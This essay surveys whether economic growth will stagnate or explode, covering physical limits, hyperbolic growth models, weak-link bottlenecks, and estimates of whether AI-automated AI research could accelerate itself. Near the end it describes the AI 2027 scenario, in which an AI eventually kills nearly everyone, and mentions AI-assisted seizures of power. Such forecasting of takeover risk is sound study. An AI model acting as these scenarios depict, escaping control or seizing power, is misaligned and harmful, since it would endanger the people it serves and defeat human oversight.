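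Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, use an imaginary country with a fixed amount of land to illustrate how output can grow when a physical resource does not. Engineers learn to build taller houses, so each plot holds more homes. Television then lets a game on one court entertain far more people than could fit around it. Similarly, the world's output per unit of power rose by about 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued and the population stopped growing, average income could rise at the same rate with no increase in power use.

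They then estimate when waste heat would stop growth on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, the planet would become uninhabitable in about 300 years. In their fuller economic model, growth reaches this limit within a few hundred years or never, depending on population growth, the pace of innovation and other uncertain inputs. They cautiously interpret "never" as at least a thousand years, which is long enough for most planning but far short of 8,200 years.

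Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), doubts that the economy can keep growing for long after physical production stops growing. Suppose that physical production levels off when it makes up half the economy, and that total output still grows tenfold every century. Physical goods then make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200, so food, energy and materials become almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, since a single rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. His argument is more convincing for energy than for food, because people can always find new uses for energy but can eat only so much. If the population is stable and the harvest sufficient, food need not take a fixed share of a rising income. Murphy's argument that efficiency cannot keep improving for centuries is harder to answer. LED lamps, for example, are already within about a factor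 of three of the theoretical limit.

The economist Bryan Caplan took the objection further on Econlib (2009). "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote, and he asked why growth of 1% or 10% a year could not continue forever in simulated worlds, where everyone could preside over a private utopia. Commenters replied that simulations run on computers, which need matter and energy. Hanson added that virtual experiences might be enjoyable but were unlikely to be so many times better than ordinary life.

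Karnofsky took up the same objection in a follow-up essay, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He grants that the economy could in principle grow that much without packing anything into an atom. People might discover an experience so good that the market values it at 10^71 times a year's world output, and only one person would need to have it. But a risk-neutral person who valued it that highly would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If the galaxy contained one person for every atom and they all took the gamble, they would probably all die.

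Karnofsky also considers a more generous case, in which the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person whose whole year consists of such seconds. He calculates that 2% annual growth would reach this total in 9,150 years, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, and the correct figure is about 9,000. If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each atom's year would have to be worth some 20 billion times as much.

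Karnofsky says his argument isn't a mathematical proof that 2% growth is impossible, and he is right not to claim one, because nobody has established how much value a given amount of matter can hold. Even so, he has a good case against Business As Usual. For 2% growth to last 10,000 years, people would probably have to redesign human experience. If they understood value well enough to do that, he thinks, they would soon arrange matter in nearly the best possible way, rather than improve it by 2% a year for millennia.

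### Why stagnation suits the slow-paced view

An easier reply for a slow-paced futurist is to accept the calculation and expect growth to fade. Karnofsky presents stagnation as a departure from Business As Usual, but to people living through it, it might look much like a longer continuation of the futures that the OECD and BCG describe.

An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a scenario in which world economic growth peaked at about 6% a year around 1965 and declines roughly as it rose, reaching 1% in the 2080s and 0.25% in the 2370s. The economy of 2992 would then be 32 times as large as that of 2012, about the same increase as 175 years of 2% growth. Growth would not run into any physical limit, and no single generation would have to see a radical transformation. The essay presents this as one possible path and also takes seriously a return to much faster growth.

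Growth could also fade for reasons other than physical limits. The economist Dietrich Vollrath argues in *Fully Grown* that American growth has slowed largely because so much has gone well. People who already have plenty of goods turn to things that improve their lives but add little to GDP. Chad Jones, another growth economist, is gloomier. According to Smith, Jones expects slower human population growth to hold back long-term economic growth, and sees AI scientists as the only way out. If Jones is right, whether growth stagnates or explodes depends on whether AI can do research.

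Stagnation would still bring changes. Murphy notes that pensions, mortgages and social insurance are all designed for a growing economy, and he expects the end of growth to remake the financial and political system. But societies could adjust over several generations, and the technology of daily life might hardly change.

### The next few decades

Even if 2% annual growth must end, it need not end soon. The economy would have to double about 232 times to reach the size of one present-day world economy per atom, and it would double only once by 2060. So someone can accept all of Karnofsky's arithmetic and still think that life in 2060 will be a richer version of life today.

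The limits are also too distant to rule out rapid change. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider the objection that physics would prevent explosive growth. They agree that physics must stop it at some point, but they can't think of a plausible scenario in which a fundamental limit, rather than an engineering one, does so early on. Physics would matter more for how long explosive growth could last. If energy use on Earth rose by 30% a year along with output, it would take about 35 years to exceed all the sunlight reaching the planet, so a decade of such growth would stay well within that limit.

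Estimates of the chance that growth at today's rate will end by 2060 depend heavily on the assumptions. If we know only that it will end within 8,200 years, and treat every year as equally likely, the chance is about 0.4%. If we instead assume that we are seeing a period of fast growth, now some 200 years old, from a random point in its life, the chance that it ends within the next 34 years is 34 in 234, or about 15%. I would not put much weight on either figure, and both include any end to today's growth rate, whether through an explosion or a gentle decline.

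### Models run to their end

Fernando Borretti argues more generally in *Futurism Is Always Extreme* (2026) that any rigorous thinking about the long-term future leads to extreme outcomes. He defines rigorous thinking as using a model, which consists of a description of the world and a rule for getting from one state to the next. The forecaster applies the rule repeatedly until nothing changes. Borretti thinks there are only two such stable states, which he calls "heaven and hell". Either minds run on computers at enormous speed and their machines capture the light of whole galaxies, or civilisation crashes to zero.

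This is too strong as a claim about models in general. Many explicit models settle at a moderate level, including the population models in which growth slows as food runs short. Center on Long-Term Risk's declining growth rates also lead to a large but unspectacular economy. Borretti could answer that moderation is not permanent, because a civilisation that stays at that level on one planet will die with its star, if nothing else destroys it first. That is fair, but it moves the extreme outcome billions of years away.

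Borretti acknowledges that the model in his example predicts the order of events but not their dates. In it, humans are smarter than computers, but computers are improving faster, so they will eventually overtake humans. Even the order depends on computers improving for long enough, since they could level off just below human ability. Quantitative models can supply dates, but he accepts that the detailed ones work only for the near future.

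Borretti's argument is therefore a much better reason to expect a strange future eventually than to act urgently now. Karnofsky, who has argued elsewhere that every view of humanity's long-run future is wild, gives an outer limit of about 8,000 years for one kind of growth, but Borretti sets no time limit. He says the ultimate future is the only thing that matters "in an existential sense", which would be a reason to care a great deal about which end state we reach. But it would be a reason to hurry only if decisions in the next few decades were likely to determine that end state, and the essay doesn't argue that they are. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2300, as Rodney Brooks does, could agree with nearly all of the essay.

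## Does economic history point to another acceleration?

Physical limits allow explosive growth but give no reason to expect it soon, so rapid-change futurists often look for one in economic history. World output now doubles in about 24 years, whereas in prehistory a doubling took many thousands of years. Some researchers think the growth rate rose in a few large jumps, and others think it rose smoothly as the economy grew. If either pattern continues, explosive growth could begin this century.

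### Growth in jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) argues that economic growth has accelerated in jumps. The version revised in May 2000 fits estimates of world output over two million years with three "growth modes", long periods of steady exponential growth.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
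| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another jump of this size followed, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Within six years of the new growth rate becoming noticeable, output would have grown by a larger factor than in all the previous growth since two million BC.

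Hanson's dates for the jump are much less precise. His estimates are 1976, 1996, or some point between 2067 and 2120, depending on what he assumed the modes had in common.

He suggested that a new growth mode might need an economy of a certain size or density before it could start. It would then grow inside the old economy, at first too small to affect the total, until it dominated. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming overtook hunting. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. A future mode could therefore already exist as a small, fast-growing sector.

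Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and recent growth has not matched Hanson's model. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, not every 6.3 years as in his fit, and he explained the difference by saying that the shift to industry was only half complete. At the halfway point, which he put in 2020, his formula implies growth of nearly 6% a year, about twice the actual rate. A later abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model* describes an economy that doubles every month or faster. But even if that estimate were 50 times too fast, growth would still be explosive.

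### Growth that rises with size

The smooth reading has a clearer mechanism. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. On Kremer's figures, the population rose about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960, from 4 million to 3 billion, while its growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2% a year.

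A more general version of the idea, for an economy of size *Y*, is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

The growth rate is then *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, the rate rises as the economy grows, which is hyperbolic growth. Starting from a size of *Y*₀, the solution is

*Y*(*t*) = (*Y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*)^(−1/*b*)

The expression in brackets falls steadily and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*abY*₀^*b*), when *Y* becomes infinite. Since *aY*₀^*b* is the initial growth rate, the time left is 1 divided by the product of *b* and that rate.

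Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and that an economy of size 1 is growing at 3% a year. It has 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67, years left:

| Year | Size of the economy | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 33.3 | 4 | 6% |
| 50 | 16 | 12% |
| 58.3 | 64 | 24% |
| 62.5 | 256 | 48% |
| 66.7 | Infinite | Infinite |

In an economy where each fourfold increase in size takes half as long as the one before, the first few decades would look much like steady growth. At a constant 3% a year, though, the economy would be only about seven times its original size by year 67.

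In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is growing more slowly than it was when they wrote.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) revived the approach using world output. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention affects everything that follows. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated *b* at about 0.55. Output reached infinity by 2047 in half of his simulated futures, and the chance that it would never do so was about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes that the model is right.

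With *b* at 0.55 and growth at 3%, the formula for the time left puts infinite output about 61 years away. If we ignore the random shocks, reaching it by 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019. Roodman's curve, like Hanson's, therefore implies that growth around 2020 should have been about twice what it was. Roodman himself found that growth was faster than his model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has fallen further and further short since 1960. When he applied the model to income per person instead of total output, the typical simulation exploded by 6600 BC.

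No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so Roodman treats infinity as a sign that the formula has left out something that eventually becomes important. Building things and spreading ideas takes time, for example, so output might become enormous without ever becoming infinite. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, an essential input, and output shoots up and then collapses to zero. The formula implies that growth will accelerate until something stops it, but we can't use it to predict what that will be or how large the economy will be by then.

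### Why growth stopped accelerating

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. Unlike most other inputs, the same idea can be used by any number of people at once. A country that doubles its factories and workers can therefore double its output with the designs it already has, and more than double it if it also improves the designs. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again.

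This feedback loop broke in the richer countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then raised incomes rather than population. In the United States, annual population growth fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

Davidson thinks the best explanation of this steady rate is that growth in the number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. He argued in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that we should not be surprised that the growth rate has stayed flat since 1880 if this explanation is right.

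The account also casts doubt on the slow-paced expectation of steady growth. In most theories meant to explain growth, the rate stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value, much as *b* has to be exactly zero in the formula above. If a steadily growing number of researchers has kept growth constant, growth should slow as the population levels off. Davidson concludes that stagnation and explosive growth are both plausible this century. The steady growth rate of the past 150 years is still a good guide to the next decade, but it is a weaker guide to the period up to 2100.

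### How AI could restart the loop

AI could take the place of the missing people. If AI systems can substitute for human labour in both production and research, a richer economy can pay for more of them. The additional systems would produce more ideas, and those ideas would raise output, which would pay for still more systems. By default, Davidson expects this loop to make growth accelerate again, as the old one did before 1880.

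In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that an economy could grow explosively, even if research produced nothing new, just by building AI workers quickly, provided that each one was cheap enough. From an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, they calculate that hardware of equal power costs about $15,000. If an AI system running on that hardware could do the work of an average American worker, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year as long as it invested at least a fifth of its output. Many Western countries have saved that much in the past. The result depends crucially on AI software matching the brain's efficiency across a worker's whole job, including manual tasks.

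They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Both estimates cover the whole century, so neither implies that explosive growth is likely within a few decades.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence for a smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also looked at newer archaeological data, some of it based on radiocarbon dating. The best-founded data sets were at least weakly in tension with a smooth acceleration. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the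 Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change fits the data at least as well as a smooth acceleration does.

Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a long reply. An error of 50% in the population estimate for AD 1 would remove the apparent acceleration between that date and 1500, and the real error could easily be larger. But he thought losing this evidence should mostly make people less certain. The data are better after 1500, and the rise in growth since then does not fit well with a series of three steady growth modes.

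Roodman had already tested the effect of errors in the old data. When he multiplied or divided the most ancient figures by nearly three, and later ones by less, his median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. The test offers limited reassurance because it shifts all the figures in the same direction, and Garfinkel's complaint is that nobody knows the pattern of the errors. In the forum discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *b* equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. He also conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

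Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another until about 1500. Davidson reports that their ranking by technological level at that date exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. This is striking evidence for Kremer's mechanism that does not depend on tracing growth from century to century, although it covers only five cases.

Garfinkel's criticism is a strong reason to doubt any date taken from the curve, including 2047. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about AI, which depends much more on whether machines can replace workers and researchers than on how fast the Roman Empire grew.

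### Harder ideas and fewer people

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, presents the best-known evidence for slowing progress. By their count, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also studied total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and equipment. US data from 1930 to 2015 suggest that each time productivity doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about 8.6 times as much research.

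On that estimate, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, productivity can grow by only about 0.3% a year in the long run. Productivity in rich countries has grown faster than this partly because a rising share of their people became researchers, but that share can't rise forever. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones calculated that if the population kept shrinking instead of levelling off, new ideas would arrive ever more slowly and living standards would stop rising.

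The economic historian Robert Gordon gives a different reason to expect slow growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, running water, the car and other inventions of the century after 1870 transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Computers changed a narrower part of life, mostly communication, entertainment and the handling of information. American productivity has grown much more slowly since 1970 than in the half-century before, with only a partial recovery in the decade after 1994.

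In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) go further and question whether productivity has ever grown exponentially. They find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year fifty years later, when it has reached 200.

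These findings make a good case that growth will slow down if people keep doing the research. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did it, because the theory that predicts a slowdown also predicts an acceleration once output can buy researchers. Suppose an economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and its spending on research. Doubling the machines and workers is enough to double output. On Bloom and his colleagues' figures, doubling the research eventually raises productivity by about 25%, so output rises to about 2.5 times what it was. The economy can then more than double its inputs in the next round, and growth accelerates.

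Inputs that nobody can multiply, such as land, weaken this effect. *Explosive growth from AI automation* shows that growth still accelerates as long as doubling all the other inputs, with technology unchanged, raises output by at least about 60%. Fixed inputs would need a weight of about a third in production to prevent this acceleration. Roodman gave natural resources a weight of a tenth in his illustrative model. But all these calculations assume that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and many economists think this assumption is the weak point.

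### Weak links

Suppose a product requires ten tasks that each take an hour, and doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. Now suppose AI does nine of the tasks instantly and for free. Someone still has to spend an hour on the tenth, so ten hours of work now produce ten units instead of one. Further improvements to the AI at those nine tasks cannot raise output any more.

Firms can usually redesign a product to need less of a scarce task. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, as in the example, firms must use the tasks in fixed proportions. At any value below one, every task remains essential. If people do the remaining share *h* of the tasks and can all move into them, output can rise by at most a factor of *h*^(−1/(1−σ)). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this formula to AI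 research.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum rise in output if σ = 0 | Maximum rise in output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit from this source | No limit from this source |

Computers illustrate the effect. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. He thinks AI may well raise growth above 2%, but the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

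Weak links limit how far partial automation can take an economy, but on their own they don't rule out a decade of explosive growth. At 30% a year, an economy would take nearly nine years to grow tenfold and more than 17 to grow a hundredfold. The actual growth rate depends on how quickly machines take over further tasks and how quickly firms adopt those machines.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti try to measure this speed. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti call one of their measurements "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research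 tool which tasks had been automated and when.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, which would fit the views of most slow-paced futurists. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti describe this explosion as notably slow, but it comes only 13 years after Roodman's date, even though their model is designed to show how weak links restrain growth. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in that scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

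Other economists disagree about the nearer future. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, assuming it could profitably take over only a small share of tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have made the economy less than 1% larger by his estimate and about 7% larger by theirs. Commenting on Jones's work, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) argues that AI could advance rapidly and cause major changes while total growth still looked modest for a couple of decades.

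Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Both groups can accept the formula and still disagree about which tasks will remain for people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) predicts that physical work will be the lasting bottleneck. In its model, people keep working even when computing power is unlimited, because it assumes that machines can never do at least one essential physical task. In a 2026 model summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

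Weak links may not delay the dangers of AI as much as its benefits. Jones points out that when every link is essential, breaking a single one can do enormous harm. An AI system that could only write software would leave most of the economy's weak links in place, so growth might hardly change. But someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

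## Could AI research speed itself up?

AI that could only write software and run experiments on computers could still do AI research, even though it would leave most of the economy's weak links in place. Most current claims of urgency rest on this possibility, because recursive self-improvement might compress decades of progress into a few years. Good described this process in 1965, and AI companies now write about it as something that could happen soon. In June 2026, two Anthropic employees wrote that AI might soon design and train its own successors. Each new version of Claude, the company's AI model, "could be built by the version before it", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

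Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether AI's capacity for research grows faster than new discoveries become harder to make.

### The tipping point

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows down, because two systems need three months to write six papers and four systems need four and a half months to write 18. If those doublings instead take three papers and then four and a half, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, an endless series of doublings would fit into the first eight months.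 Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson model AI progress on the assumption that no new chips are built. They call the case in which progress accelerates a "software intelligence explosion", and they study it because it would not depend on building factories first.

The same idea can be written as a simple formula. Let *A* be the quality of AI, measured by how much research it can do, and let its growth rate be proportional to *A*^(*r*−1), where *r* measures the returns to research effort. This is the formula for hyperbolic growth again, with *r* − 1 in place of *b*. Each time *A* doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long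 as the first. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer than the last.

The tipping point matters less than the difference between finite and infinite progress suggests. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times better. If the first took three months, all ten would take about 17 months with *r* at 1.2, two and a half years with *r* at 1, and five years with *r* at 0.8. Even over five years, this would be a very large change for society to absorb.

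Eth and Davidson define *r* a little differently, as the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(1−1/*r*). The tipping point is still 1, but with an *r* of 1.2 each doubling now takes 11% less time than the one before, and with an *r* of 0.8 it takes 19% more. The estimates below use this definition.

### How weak are the estimates of *r*?

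Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any research by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly the human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates, most from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
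| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

The computer vision estimate is the most relevant, because the field uses the same kind of neural networks as today's leading AI and the estimate measures savings in computing power. It is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers, which ignores their skill and how much computing power they had. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4.

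Five months later, Davidson and Houlden started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it step by step in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also lets companies train more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training, such as fine-tuning, add to the gains | 4 |
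| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with new methods to discover on it | 1.7 |
| Discoveries become harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the tipping point, and a small change to one step would move it. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Using 1.7 would have lowered the final estimate to about 1.02, and using 2.5 would have raised it to 1.5. They gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. They acknowledge that guesswork strongly influences their results.

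Their forecast depends less on *r* than one might expect, because AI researchers would speed up progress as soon as they started work. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that research output rises with the square root of labour, because computing power for experiments stays fixed. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up research about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, since researchers working in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work, so research becomes about 15 times as fast overall. Surveys of a handful of AI researchers pointed to speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. To be cautious, Davidson and Houlden used a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

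With these assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and ChatGPT. Most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up, because at their median values each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. If software progress stayed constant at eight times its recent pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress. They count that as four years of overall AI progress, because software has supplied about half of AI progress so far.

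Progress of this kind must stop somewhere, since no program running on a pocket calculator could match a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that becoming an expert takes a person about 10^24 computing operations, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden expect that software could improve well beyond the human level, because people spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their work and don't live long enough to learn all that their brains could hold. They put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten, but call this a "massive remaining uncertainty". Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement.

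### From better AI to a century of technology

The scenario *AI 2027* describes the loop through a fictional company called OpenBrain, which trains a series of AI agents and uses each of them to help build the next. An early agent makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. A later one writes code better than any human, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. Progress is then only four times as fast as humans alone could manage, because good ideas and computing power are still scarce. The next agent is better than any human at AI research as a whole. With 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed, OpenBrain makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and builds AI that it can control. In the other, it keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

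Davidson and Houlden calculate that this scenario fits about six years of AI progress into the eight months between the superhuman coder and an AI far better than any human at AI research. Superintelligence in every field follows five months later, for a total of about ten years of progress in 13 months. In their own model, there is about a 20% chance of faster progress. By their estimates, the scenario is aggressive but not absurd, provided that AI can do all of AI research.

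In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider research of every kind and mainly compare two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's capacity for research grows about 25-fold a year, as companies buy more chips, train larger systems and run them more efficiently. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research as humans do in some year. At that rate it would contribute 25% as much a year later, about six times as much as humans the year after, and more than 150 times as much the year after that. This could happen even if *r* were below 1, because much of the growth comes from spending on hardware.

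Ideas become harder to find as productivity rises, which could prevent AI research from producing a century of progress in ten years. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that in the American economy, research must grow about 8.6-fold each time productivity doubles to sustain the same growth rate. A century of growth at 1% a year multiplies productivity by 2.7, so research would have to grow about 22-fold to keep up the old pace and about 220-fold to keep up ten times that pace. AI capacity growing 25-fold a year would reach that level less than two years after matching the human total. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas is therefore not enough to defeat the argument if AI capacity keeps growing at this rate. But nobody knows whether it can do so for that long, and the calculation assumes that additional thinkers are as useful as the first ones and never have to wait for a factory or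 a clinical trial.

MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-assisted seizures of power, and disputes over resources in space. These decisions might all come within a few years, while elections and treaty negotiations would take as long as they do today.

### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known case against this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That would require very fast growth to persist for a long time, and he thinks defenders of the idea have given far too little evidence for such an unusual claim. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. He adds that large increases in computing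 power have often brought much smaller gains in what machines can do.

The point about ideas is true, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. The number of researchers needed to double chip density has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled roughly 20 times in the same period. Davidson has estimated an *r* of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for recent AI chips. Although chip research became much harder, progress would still have accelerated if the chips had been able to do the research.

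Thorstad's doubt about intelligence is harder to answer. Efficiency is easy to measure, because a company can count how many copies of a system its computers will run. No one has a similar measure of how much smarter a system has become, so Davidson and Houlden have to guess how many extra copies an increase in ability would be worth. A thousandfold improvement in software may well make AI only somewhat better at choosing what to study.

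Thorstad's criticism also applies more strongly to some forecasts than to others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, which would require the sustained growth that Thorstad doubts. Making three years of progress in one year would require much less sustained growth, but it might still leave human researchers far behind if AI had already matched them when it began.

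Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem, which is that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They say the field neglected neural networks for decades, and that most of its work for the past ten years has relied on one design, the transformer. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers, so AI might multiply papers without producing many new ideas. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by several of the people behind *AI 2027*, accepts that conformity could slow AI research but points out that it could slow any activity. The reply also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will increase gradually. Its argument doesn't depend on a sudden moment when self-improvement begins, because progress can accelerate smoothly and still become extremely fast.

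### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers find better methods largely by testing them, and the tests need chips. All the estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers rather than hardware. This is the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives computing power a weight of about two-thirds in AI research and labour one-third. Doubling labour alone would then raise research output by only 26%. This weighting would reduce *r* by a factor of about three, to below 1.

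Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller reduction for the same reason, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three at that step, their final *r* would have been about 0.5. In their model, an eightfold initial speed-up would then fade so quickly that the first year would bring only about 15 months of AI progress.

Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips:

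- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
- AI with plenty of time to think could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse the result more thoroughly.

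They acknowledge a weakness in the first of these replies. As AI improves, researchers may need to experiment on ever larger systems to learn anything useful about the best ones, which could use up the savings.

Training could also slow progress, because a new system can take months to train however quickly AI designs it. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, and when Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, the broad result stayed the same.

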